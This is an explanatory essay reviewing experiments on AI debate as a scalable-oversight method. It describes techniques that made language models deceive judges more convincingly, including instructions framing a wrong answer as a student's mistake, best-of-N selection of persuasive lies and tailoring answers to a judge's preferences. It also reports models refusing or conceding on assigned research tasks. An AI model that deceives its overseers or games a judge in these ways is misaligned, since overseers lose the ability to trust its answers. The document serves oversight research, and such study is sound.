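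Free-text debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided awkward questions by pretending not to understand them, then steered the discussion elsewhere with new questions. They could also frame the problem in a misleading way and fill in the details with claims that were individually true. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking that framing.

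Ambiguity also helped dishonest debaters. For example, a dishonest debater might argue that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "the iceberg's displacement" increases, so the water spills over. If the phrase means the ice alone, the premise is true but doesn't imply that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, the conclusion follows but the premise is false. The debater can switch between the two meanings depending on which step the opponent attacks. Honest debaters had only a few hundred characters to explain the trick, and judges often didn't understand the explanation.

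The team responded by requiring debaters to break their arguments into numbered claims and focus on one disputed claim at a time. Debaters could also cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent that didn't know how the debate had gone since, which makes it harder to change the meaning of a word halfway through. People can't copy themselves, so human debaters imitated this by going back to an earlier point and replaying the debate in good faith. The new rules seemed to help with ambiguity, but obfuscated arguments remained a problem.

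In this experiment, by contrast, Barnes and Christiano counted a successful lie as progress, because they wanted a method that would survive the "most devious dishonest debating strategies" they could find. In one debate, Barnes played both sides, so neither had an advantage in skill or knowledge. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the dishonest argument, which used a principle from fluid dynamics, was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

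Two years later, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) at New York University tried the reading test with paid writers in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They selected 14 experienced freelancers, who each wrote a short argument for one of two answers and picked one to three quotes to support it. The writers didn't respond to each other. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the material. Some saw only the story, some also saw both writers' quotes, and some saw the story, the quotes and the arguments.

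The quotes helped judges answer correctly, but adding the arguments didn't help further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that was especially tempting by both of the study's measures. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes added, and 71.7% with both the quotes and the arguments. Almost a quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they had come to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

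Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) suspected that debate needs rebuttals, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* they added a round of counter-arguments. This time they kept only the better half of their judges and allowed up to five minutes per decision. Judges given only the story and the quotes were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments, but the difference was not significant. When the researchers changed the bonuses to encourage judges to abstain unless they were quite sure, the arguments again made no significant difference.

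The 2022 experiments did more than the 2023 one to get full effort from the dishonest side. Because wrong answers are harder to defend, the single-turn study paid writers 50 cents for each judge they persuaded of a wrong answer and 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a correct one. The two-turn study paid 75 cents and 20 cents.

Parrish and colleagues also checked the writing in the two-turn study, regardless of who won. They chose four stories at random and rated every argument from 1 to 10 by whether they could think of a better one, to test whether writers had made a reasonable best effort. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Two people rating the same argument typically differed by more than a point, so gaps this small are weak evidence that the dishonest writers did worse, and there is no sign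 in the ratings that they gave up.

### Skill, incentives or format

| Experiment | Debaters | Incentive to lie well | What the judge had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Christiano, 2020 | Researchers and contractors | The aim was to break the method | The debate | Free-text debates unreliable |
| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, single-turn | Selected freelance writers | Five times the bonus | Quotes, arguments and 90 seconds with the story | Quotes helped, arguments didn't |
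| Parrish and colleagues, 2022, two-turn | Selected freelance writers | Almost four times the bonus | The same plus rebuttals, for up to 5 minutes per decision | No benefit from arguments |
| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Mostly competitive debaters | A separate leaderboard | The debate, verified quotes and answers to questions | 84%, against 74% for consultancy |

Debate did best in the experiment that put the least pressure on the dishonest side, as we'd expect if weak lying had inflated the 2023 result. But the experiments differ in so many other ways that this pattern isn't enough to tell whether it did.

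The most important difference is probably what each experiment compared debate with. The 2022 experiment compared it with letting judges skim the story and read quotes chosen by both sides. Those judges already had much of what a debate provides, because two opponents had picked out the evidence. In 2023, the comparison was with a single adviser who lied half of the time, and no group of judges saw the quotes without the arguments. The 2023 result is therefore compatible with the 2022 finding that most of debate's benefit comes from the rival quotes. Khan and colleagues' quote-only debates also suggest this.

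Michael and colleagues attribute the difference to the format. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect the opponent to get another chance to expose a lie. Their judges could ask questions, and had to rely on the debate because they couldn't see the story. The judges' questions also helped honest debaters. In pilot debates without questions, they often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing their case was to someone who hadn't read the story.

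A little evidence on debate length comes from language models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained one model for single-turn debates and found that judges were as accurate as with two turns. So going from one turn to two may matter little, as the 2022 studies also suggest. This evidence doesn't show what happens when a judge can keep asking questions until satisfied.

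Skill is the least convincing explanation. The 2023 debaters were more experienced at arguing than the freelance writers, which may have helped the honest side find better evidence. But the OpenAI debaters understood their physics questions well, and their skill helped the dishonest side at least as much. The difference in subject seems a more likely explanation. On the reading test, the judge can eventually check a lie about the plot against a quote from the story. In the physics debates, the judge had no verified text to consult, and a clever debater could exploit the judge's confusion about unfamiliar concepts.

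A general skill gap between debaters can't account for the 84% accuracy in the 2023 experiment. The experiment assigned sides at random, so the better of two debaters was as likely to have the wrong answer as the correct one, and a skill gap would push accuracy towards 50%. But people may be better at defending what they believe, or try harder when they do, and random assignment doesn't cancel this out.

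Real disputes lack that protection. Michael and colleagues compare debate with trials, whose critics complain that verdicts depend on the lawyers' skill and that American prosecutors often have more money and better access to evidence than the defence. They suggest having one AI model argue both sides to avoid such imbalances.

None of these four experiments deliberately varied the debaters' effort, which is necessary to measure its effect. Researchers could do this by giving dishonest debaters a bonus of 10 cents on some questions and ten dollars on others, chosen at random. If accuracy stayed near 84% as the bonus rose, we could be fairly confident that the dishonest side hadn't been holding back. The experiments also didn't pair experienced debaters with novices and switch which of them defended the correct answer, which would have measured the effect of skill.

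## Models told to argue for the wrong answer

The human debaters may sometimes have given up on a hopeless answer, but nobody had trained them not to defend it. Language models have usually had safety training, and experiments with them give some idea of how much this training weakens the dishonest side.

### GPT-4 as a dishonest adviser

Michael and colleagues added GPT-4 to their reading-test experiment in July 2023. The model argued both sides in 87 debates and was the consultant in 76 consultancies. Human judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, so adding an opponent made no measurable difference.

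In consultancies with GPT-4, judges were right more often when the model had to defend the wrong answer (87%) than when it had to defend the correct one (74%). Human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, about three times as often as GPT-4.

The percentages fit an even split, with 38 consultancies in which GPT-4 lied and 38 in which it told the truth. The judge would then have been correct in 33 of the first group and 28 of the second, and with samples this small, chance could easily produce a difference of five. The evidence for a gap between GPT-4 and people is stronger. GPT-4 fooled the judge about five times in 38, and people did so about 19 times in 48.

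Because there are only two possible answers, a judge who catches the adviser lying for one of them knows the other is correct. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gave itself away through clumsy lies, or by supplying good evidence for the other answer when the judge questioned it. An honest adviser can't send an equally clear signal, because however good its evidence is, the judge may still suspect that it is holding back a quote that would change the judge's mind.

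Suppose a judge hears 100 advisers, half of them liars, and believes everyone who doesn't give themselves away. If 80% of the liars give themselves away, the judge catches 40 of them, wrongly believes the other ten, and rightly believes the 50 honest advisers, so the judge is right 90% of the time. If only 20% of the liars give themselves away, the same rule makes the judge right only 60% of the time.

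GPT-4 was also weak when arguing for the right answer. Honest human consultants convinced the judge about 88% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than GPT-4 did. As a consultant, GPT-4 presented 169 characters of new quotation per round, compared with 402 for people, and 26% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotes, compared with 2% for people. In debates, judges rated its responses to its opponent 1.6 out of 5 on average, and people's 2.5. The judges' scores, which penalised misplaced confidence and extra rounds, were worse on average with GPT-4 than if they had said 50% at the start and stopped.

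GPT-4's poor lying had at least two possible causes. It argued badly in general, perhaps because the researchers hadn't refined its instructions enough, as they acknowledge. They also think that training it to be helpful and honest may have made it a worse liar. GPT-4 trailed people by 27 points when lying and by 14 when telling the truth, which suggests that general weakness wasn't the only cause, but the experiment can't show what else was involved.

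### Concession and the attempts to prevent it

The most obvious way for a debater to lie badly is to concede. Khan and colleagues saw this while choosing a test for their 2024 experiments. One candidate was MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions in many subjects. Defending a wrong answer to a maths question requires a proof of something false, and the models often couldn't write a convincing one. They gave up, or put an error into the solution and then pointed it out. Rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem.

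The researchers attribute the concessions to safety training, because RLHF rewards honesty. But a person without that training would also struggle to prove a false theorem. A concession in mathematics may therefore mean either that the model is unwilling to deceive or that the wrong answer is indefensible, and counting concessions doesn't distinguish the two. If the answer is indefensible, the judge's success is a point in favour of debate.

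Concessions were rarer on the reading test. A story of about 7,000 tokens usually contains some lines that seem to support a wrong answer, particularly when that answer is the best distractor. Using the best distractor should lower judge accuracy, because the dishonest debater has better material and less reason to give up. Kenton and colleagues generally drew the wrong answer at random from the available options, which should make the honest side's job easier. Tempting wrong answers are probably the more realistic test, because a capable liar who could choose its own answer, as in Irving's original game, would not choose one at random.

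Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every careful reader got right, which also favours the honest side. An experiment needs a clear right answer to score the judge, so the honest debater nearly always has a clear case to make.

The researchers also tried giving the dishonest debater its own instructions, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but the debates themselves were worse. Knowing that its answer was wrong made the model more likely to admit it. Choosing instructions by judge accuracy would have favored the version that made the dishonest side weaker.

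They therefore gave both debaters identical instructions apart from the answer each had to defend, and scored each version of the instructions by how often a debater won across both sides. A model that concedes when defending the wrong answer lowers its win rate but raises judge accuracy. A better version of the instructions might also leave accuracy unchanged because it strengthens both sides equally.

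The experimenters also tried some simple remedies. They began each exchange as if the model had already confirmed which answer it was defending, which noticeably reduced concessions by Claude 2.1. They required consultants to restate their side in private notes before writing to the judge. But models sometimes conceded even when explicitly told not to, and changes that worked for Claude models didn't always work for GPT models.

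*Critique-and-refinement*, a technique for improving the debaters, made concessions more common. A second model criticises a draft argument, and the debater then revises it. A critic that can see the story may point out that the argument contradicts the text, and a dishonest debater can't fix that without changing sides. The researchers told debaters that they could ignore criticism that would weaken their case, and told critics to help the debater defend its assigned answer. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise an argument, and the researchers then used the original draft.

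Small changes in wording could affect the results. Rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions led to concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Each question had one honest and one dishonest consultancy, so this could raise consultancy accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, but that was from a single edit, and the researchers made many.

A small course project in 2024 tried to stop GPT-4 from conceding when it was told to defend wrong answers to the abstract algebra questions in MMLU. GPT-4 conceded by default, even when the instructions forbade it. Concessions almost disappeared when the project instead asked GPT-4 to work out how a student might arrive at the wrong answer by mistake, and then to write the student's solution with confidence.

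GPT-4 could evidently write a confident false solution, so inability alone didn't explain its earlier concessions. But the author checked only whether GPT-4 conceded, not whether the new solutions would fool a judge. The project's earlier attempt at full debates had failed, partly because its judge, GPT-3.5, was erratic. Replacing two words in the judge's instructions cut its correct answers from seven to two out of eight.

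The method also requires telling the model which answer is wrong, so the experimenter needs an answer key. It is useful for testing whether debate still works against better liars, but it would not work in a real debate system, where the supervisor is using debate to find the answer.

### Choosing the most persuasive of many attempts

Best-of-N sampling can strengthen the dishonest side without anyone telling it that it is dishonest. Khan and colleagues applied it to consultants, using a scoring model that couldn't see the story. The scoring model rated each version of an argument by how likely it would be to choose the consultant's answer after reading that version. The researchers varied the number of versions, and GPT-4-Turbo judged the results.

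The selection helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, so judge accuracy fell. As an invented example, if honest consultants convince the judge 85% of the time and dishonest ones 50%, the judge is right 85% of the time with honest consultants and 50% with dishonest ones, for an average of 67.5%. If selection raises the persuasion rates to 87% and 60%, the judge is right 87% of the time with honest consultants but 40% with dishonest ones, and accuracy drops to 63.5%. If every consultant convinced the judge, accuracy would be 50%.

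Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training. They say models fine-tuned with RLHF already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so the wrong side gains more from selection, which lets it try out deceptive approaches. Their debates provide some support for this. When GPT-4-Turbo scored sixteen candidate arguments, the dishonest debater's scores varied much more than the honest one's. The dishonest debater produced many poor arguments and a few good ones, and selection removed the poor ones.

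Selecting the best of several attempts should be particularly effective against accidental concessions. Suppose a model concedes at random in half of its attempts at an argument. The chance that it concedes in every attempt is 1 in 16 with four attempts and 1 in 65,536 with sixteen. But if a model concedes because the question is hopeless, it will probably concede in all sixteen attempts, leaving no better argument to select.

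Safety training isn't the only possible explanation. An honest consultant who already convinces the judge most of the time has little room to improve, while a dishonest one has plenty, so an adviser with no safety training could show the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues note that the models in their own study had RLHF for honesty, among other things, which may have hampered the dishonest side. They suggest repeating the study with helpful-only models. If dishonest consultants without honesty training still gained more from selection, safety training couldn't be the reason. A *base model*, which has been trained only to predict text, isn't a good substitute for a helpful-only model because it follows instructions too poorly.

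Kenton and colleagues also tried selection in debates, though unlike in Khan's method, the debater model itself chose its best attempt. Choosing from four attempts instead of using a single one made the debaters somewhat more persuasive but didn't change judge accuracy much. If accidental concessions had been raising accuracy on their nine tasks, discarding most of them should have lowered it. This is mild evidence that such concessions didn't contribute much to their results, although better arguments from the honest side could have offset a drop in accuracy.

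### Safety-trained models that lie well

A larger experiment with a later model suggests that safety training doesn't make models hopeless liars, despite the 2023 result. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid human persuaders. They recruited 1,242 people online, of whom 888 took a ten-question quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts, and each had two possible answers.

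Some participants took the quiz alone. Others chatted in real time with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were promoting, which gave them a reason to lie convincingly when that answer was wrong.

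Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders whether it promoted the right or the wrong answer, and its advantage was larger for the wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude promoted it and 35.4% of the time when a person did, a gap of 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 14.8). When the persuader promoted the correct answer, they chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a person. The 45.7% includes people who would have chosen the wrong answer without any persuasion, but quiz takers who chatted with a deceptive Claude did worse than those who took the quiz alone.

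The setting resembles consultancy, so we can compare the results with those of Michael and colleagues. The quiz accuracy figures are simple averages of the honest and dishonest conditions.

| Adviser | Judge sided with it when it was right | Judge sided with it when it was wrong | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reading test | 74% | 13% | 80% |
| People, reading test | 88% | 40% | 74% |
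| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, quiz | 89% | 46% | 71% |
| Paid people, quiz | 85% | 35% | 75% |

Only comparisons within each experiment are fair, because quiz takers could use their own knowledge and the judges on the reading test couldn't. The more persuasive adviser, which was the human on the reading test and the AI in the quiz, left people less accurate.

Claude had an easier task than a dishonest debater, because nobody argued against it or checked its claims against a text. Liu and colleagues think it persuaded people partly by expressing more conviction than the human persuaders did. That might work less well against an opponent who can point out that a confident claim is false. Claude's persuasiveness declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' didn't. The human persuaders it beat were online participants, whereas most of the consultants in the 2023 experiment were competitive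 debaters.

Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a safety-trained model from 2024, argued convincingly for false answers when instructed to, and developers have released several generations of stronger models since. GPT-4's failure as a liar in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how a safety-trained model will behave today, at least on questions where it has some room to make things up.

### Which way the bias runs

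When models argue poorly for the wrong answer, judge accuracy rises in consultancy as well as in debate, because the judge catches more of the dishonest consultants. The absolute accuracy figures for both are therefore too high if the dishonest side was weak. The effect on the gap between them is less obvious.

As in the earlier formula, let *c* be the share of questions on which the dishonest side concedes and *a* the judge's accuracy in contested debates. Let *d* be the share of the time dishonest consultants deceive the judge when they don't concede. Suppose the same rates would have applied to the conceded questions if the dishonest side had argued them.

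Without concessions, the debate judge would have been wrong on a share 1 − *a* of the conceded questions, so concessions add *c* × (1 − *a*) to debate accuracy. In consultancy, they help only when the consultant is dishonest, which is half the time, so they add ½ × *c* × *d*. Concessions therefore make debate's lead over consultancy look too small if 1 − *a* is less than half of *d*, and too large if it is more than half.

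In the 2023 experiment with humans, the judges were wrong in 16% of debates, and dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time. The debate figure is slightly below half the consultancy figure, which is 20%, so these results fall narrowly within the range where the lead looks too small. The table treats these as the true rates for both methods and shows what an experimenter would have reported if the dishonest side had conceded on some questions.

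| Share of questions conceded | Reported debate accuracy | Reported consultancy accuracy | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 74% | 10 points |
| 20% | 87% | 78% | 9 points |
| 40% | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| 60% | 94% | 86% | 8 points |

With concessions on 60% of the questions, debate accuracy looks about ten points too high, but debate's lead over consultancy looks only about two points too small. An experiment with many concessions could therefore roughly show whether debate beats consultancy but badly overestimate how reliable debate is.

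If debate works less well, the bias in its lead reverses. Suppose the debate judge is right only 65% of the time on contested questions and dishonest consultants succeed 60% of the time. The judge's 35% error rate is higher than 30%, half the consultants' success rate, so concessions make debate's lead look too large. If contested debates are no better than guessing, the error rate is 50%, and half the consultants' success rate can never exceed that. Concessions then can't hide any of debate's advantage, and they will usually create one that doesn't exist. The reassuring claim that weak liars understate debate's lead holds only where an opponent can refute most good lies, and the experiments are supposed to establish that.

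Lies can also be weak without any concession, as GPT-4's mostly seem to have been. The 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of how much this affects the results. Accuracy with GPT-4 was 80% in consultancy and 78% in debate. If we replace GPT-4's lies as a consultant with the human consultants' lies and keep its honest record, consultancy accuracy falls to 67%, the average of 74% and 60%. Debate would then have gained on consultancy unless better lies also lowered debate accuracy by at least 13 points.

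Khan and colleagues' results fit this account. Their consultants, which also had sixteen attempts at each argument, were much better liars. Human judges were right 78% of the time in consultancy, ten points less often than in debate, and model judges were right 54% of the time, 22 points less often. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the researchers found that the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These consultants often quoted passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided those that would have shown it was wrong.

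But better lying can't be the whole reason debate beat consultancy in 2024 but not in 2023. In an early trial, Khan and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 as the 2023 experiment, without best-of-N, and human judges still did better with debate than with consultancy. The two teams also wrote different instructions for the models and recruited different judges, and either could explain the different results.

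Debaters that are bad at lying could do more damage if developers used debate for training. Michael and colleagues warn against training only debaters that have already learned to be helpful and honest. The honest side would never learn to answer the most successful lies because it would never face them, and a more capable system might discover those lies later.

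## Debaters that argue for or against what they believe

Safety training can weaken a debater that knows its answer is wrong. Honesty training gives a debater no reason to argue badly for a wrong answer it believes, because the debater isn't lying.

### Falsehood and lying

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that earlier experiments treated defending a wrong answer as lying. They instead define lying as asserting something you think is false, even if it turns out to be true. This gives four possible positions, since a debater can defend a right or wrong answer and can either believe it or not.

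| | Believes the correct answer | Believes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned the correct answer | Sincere and right | Arguing for the truth without believing it |
| Assigned the wrong answer | Lying | Sincere and mistaken |

In the OpenAI team's puzzle about an ice cube with an air bubble in it, the water level stays the same when the ice melts, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. A model that thinks the escaping air makes the level fall would defend that answer sincerely. A copy of the model assigned to defend the correct answer would be arguing for something it thought was false.

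Copies of one model share their beliefs, so in self-play one side always argues against what it believes. That side is the dishonest debater if the model is right about the question, and the honest debater if the model is wrong.

Suppose the judge sides with the sincere debater a share *s* of the time, whether or not that debater is right. If the model believes the correct answer on a share *p* of the questions, judge accuracy is *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*). With *s* at 80%, the judge is right 77% of the time if the model is right about 95% of the questions, and 62% if the model is right about 70%. In both cases, the judge would do better to ask the model for its opinion and accept it. Debate is meant for models whose opinions we can't simply accept, so an advantage that comes only from belief is of little use.

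A strong model will usually know the answers on the reading test, so the dishonest debater really is lying most of the time. This is less safe to assume in subjects where the model makes many mistakes.

### Debates on questions without right answers

Carro and colleagues used questions with no agreed answer to separate the effect of belief from the effect of truth. They began with 300 questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a web developer should disable a social network's privacy settings to make money from the data. Another 50 were contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

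Carro and colleagues asked each model for a clear position on every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed sides, which left 145. They call this way of measuring beliefs relatively weak, and it shows only that a model consistently gives the same answer.

The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. In the simultaneous debates, every pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge read every debate in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question.

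All four models had higher ratings, based on who beat whom, when they argued for the side they believed in. The size of this gap had little to do with a model's overall strength. In a second set of debates, where the debaters took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as strong as o3 when both argued for what they believed, but fell well behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs. Consultants also won more often with the side they believed in, whether they chose it or the researchers assigned it.

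Carro and colleagues then had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had made for and against its beliefs on the same question, without telling GPT-5 which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though they lost more often. These arguments also attacked the opponent more.

Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes people more mental effort and leads to longer, more elaborate stories, which can look like better arguments. They say it is unclear how far this applies to AI systems. They also read their results as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

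### Did the judge just agree with the debaters?

That reading requires the judge to have responded to something in the sincere arguments. Each model argued both sides of every question against every other model, so if only the quality of debating mattered, each side would have won about half the time. On average, the side that won more often on a question won 84.5% of the verdicts, compared with about 60% if the judge had tossed a coin. The side a debater was on clearly mattered a great deal. For comparison, the strongest debater, o3, won 80% of its simultaneous debates against the weakest, Gemini.

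Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. If the judge tends to share the debaters' opinions, that alone could produce the result. Suppose the judge agrees with a debater's opinion on 90% of the questions and picks the side it already favours 84.5% of the time, regardless of the arguments. The debater would win 78% of its debates when arguing for what it believes and 22% when arguing against it, even if it argued equally well in both cases. If the judge shared the debater's opinion on only half of the questions, the difference would disappear.

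The 90% is invented, because the experiment didn't measure the judge's beliefs. But language models from different companies probably agree about most of these questions, such as whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have or whether a judge should accept a bribe. The researchers dropped every question on which a model wavered, which probably left many where one side is much easier to defend. On such questions, debaters arguing for what they believe may have an advantage just because they have the better case.

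GPT-5's ratings fit this explanation, because the weaker arguments could win if the judge had already settled on an answer. But the ratings are not strong evidence, since GPT-5 compared single arguments taken out of their debates and may have had its own opinions.

The existing debates might allow a better test. When two models disagreed on a question, both argued for the same side at some point, but only one believed in it. If the believer did better after adjusting for the models' general skill, opinions shared by the judge and the debater couldn't explain the difference, because the judge would be ruling on the same side both times. There may be few such questions if the models mostly agreed.

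Carro and colleagues' 2026 study did look at judges' beliefs, this time on questions with correct answers. They used instructions to give some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 correct beliefs and others wrong ones, then had them judge debates. Debate pushed these judges further towards what they already believed. In one version, accuracy rose by 2 points among judges with correct beliefs and fell by 5 among those with wrong beliefs. In another, it rose by 8 and fell by 9. The human judges in that study did correct their mistakes, so the 2025 experiment might have come out differently with human judges.

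### Letting the model choose its answer

A developer using debate to find an answer wouldn't normally tell a model to defend a falsehood, so Kenton and colleagues also studied what happens when the model argues for its own answer. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for its own answer without an opponent. In *open debate*, one debater, the protagonist, argues for the model's own answer and the opponent argues for the other one.

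They reused the debates in which they had assigned the sides. They asked the debater model, Gemini Pro 1.5, the same questions directly and labelled the debater that had defended the model's answer as the protagonist. For consultancy, they kept only the runs in which the consultant had defended that answer.

This changes how debate compares with consultancy. Every debate has one side that matches the model's answer, so the open debates are the original debates with new labels, and the judge's overall accuracy stays the same. Consultancy changes because the filter removes every run in which the consultant had to argue against its own answer. Before the filter, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Afterwards, it did so only as often as the model's own answer was wrong.

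The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the extractive questions, which are about a text that the judge can't see. It was correct on 84% of the closed questions, which have no hidden text and cover subjects such as maths and science, and on 71% of the multimodal questions, which include images.

In open consultancy, the consultant was about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, so the judge's accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, the judge was somewhat less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much more accurate when the protagonist was wrong.

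The invented rates in this example follow the same pattern, using the 84% for closed questions.

| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the model's answer when it is right | 85% | 80% |
| Judge accepts the model's answer when it is wrong | 85% | 55% |
| Judge accuracy overall | 74% | 74% |

Consultancy and debate have the same overall accuracy, but they would have very different effects in training. With consultancy, wrong answers earn as much reward as right ones, so the model has no reason to correct its mistakes, whereas debate rewards right answers 25 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues consider it most important for the judge to notice when the stronger model is wrong.

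Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on the extractive questions. On the other two kinds of question, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, while weaker judges did worse with debate. Much of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy therefore came from making the consultant lie half of the time.

The judge was less accurate when the protagonist was wrong, possibly because the honest debater was handicapped by arguing against its own belief. But the questions a model gets wrong are also probably harder than average, which Kenton and colleagues suggest is why consultants who chose a wrong answer fooled the judge more often than consultants assigned one. The filtered data can't separate the two explanations, because the model's mistakes determine both which questions are in the group and which debater argues against its own belief.

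Letting the model choose also removes only some of the lying, because the protagonist argues for what it believes but its opponent, a copy with the same belief, has to argue against it. On the 71% to 88% of questions that the model gets right, the opponent is lying and has the same reasons to concede as before. Kenton and colleagues suggest also trying debates in which both sides choose freely and may pick the same answer, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

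A model's choice of side might not be sincere, either. In some of their 2025 experiments, Carro and colleagues told models what the judge was like before letting them choose. The description deliberately clashed with the model's beliefs. For example, a model that had put duty above revenge might be told that the judge was vindictive and favoured vigilante justice. The models then often chose the side the judge would like, whereas without a description they rarely abandoned their own position.

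The real judge had no such personality, because the researchers had told it to be objective. The experiment therefore shows which side the models expected to win with, not whether switching worked. A model trained to convince the judge would have a similar reason to pick whichever answer was easiest to defend. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by asking their model the question without mentioning a judge, but in a real system the model would know it was choosing an answer to defend to one.

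*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also starts from a model's own answer, with one model proposing it and a second responding as a critic. In one version, the judge sees only the proposed answer and the critic's opening. Comparing this version with the full debate helps measure how much the judge gains from the later speeches.

### Working out the disagreement together

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do not assign any model a false answer. Two different models answer each question independently, and the researchers keep only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. The models then try to find out which of them is right. In each turn, they look for the crux, the specific premise or step they disagree about, and then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree,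 or after five turns, and a weaker model judges the result.

The researchers compared this with a debate in which each model had to stick to its original answer. These models didn't start out lying either, but one that changed its mind partway through would have had to lie. The third comparison used two advisers who each made their case to the judge without seeing the other's. The 620 cases came from three sets of expert-level questions, including the graduate-level science set GPQA. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

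| Pair of models | Better model's own answer | Independent advisers | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Both pairs | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

One of the two original answers was always correct, so picking between them at random would have scored 50%, and debate did no better. These judges gained almost nothing from the debate when neither debater was lying from the start. But the judges were very weak, answering only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own, and the questions were ones a strong model had already got wrong. With stronger judges and the first pair of models, debate scored about three points higher than collaboration.

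Collaboration beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, but overall it did slightly worse than always accepting the answer of the better model in each pair. To check whether collaboration only worked by letting the stronger model win, Jiang and colleagues reran the comparison on questions chosen so that always trusting either model would score about 50%. Averaged over the 12 combinations, collaboration scored 59% and debate 42%, so deference alone doesn't seem to explain collaboration's accuracy.

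Jiang and colleagues also prove that collaboration beats debate if the judge is weak enough and the models' confidence matches how often they are right. They measure the mismatch with β, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is at least 50% confident in a wrong answer has a squared gap of at least 0.25, so it can be wrong at most 4β of the time. Allowing for mistakes by either model gives a guaranteed accuracy of about 1 − 8β. In the experiment, "high" confidence counted as 75%, so even a model that was always right and highly confident would have a β of 0.0625. The guaranteed accuracy would then be 50%, the same as guessing. The models' actual β values were higher, so the case for collaboration rests on the experimental results.

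In these experiments, both pairs of models ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607 cases. Almost all of the errors must therefore have been what Jiang and colleagues call *agreement traps*, in which both models settle on the wrong answer. These are harder to notice than lost debates because neither model objects to the wrong answer.

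GPT-4o changed its answer particularly often, switching from wrong to right in 50% of its recorded moves and from right to wrong in 36%. Claude Sonnet 4 switched about half as often, so its answer usually prevailed, including when it was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and collaboration are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model. Collaboration may well be more vulnerable, because a dishonest model only has to stick to its answer until a model like GPT-4o gives in, and the judge then sees two experts who agree. In a debate, the honest side has to keep objecting, and a judge may eventually see its point.

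## Tournaments that rate each debater on both sides

Claude Sonnet 4 usually prevailed over GPT-4o when they discussed their disagreements, but a win rate doesn't show whether a model won because the facts favored it or because it argued more skillfully. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tried to separate the two by holding a tournament between different debaters and giving each one a rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one.

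### How the ratings work

The ratings are Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to compare players. Researchers fit them to the results so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. If debater 1 has the rating E₁ and debater 2 has E₂, the predicted share of debates that debater 1 wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

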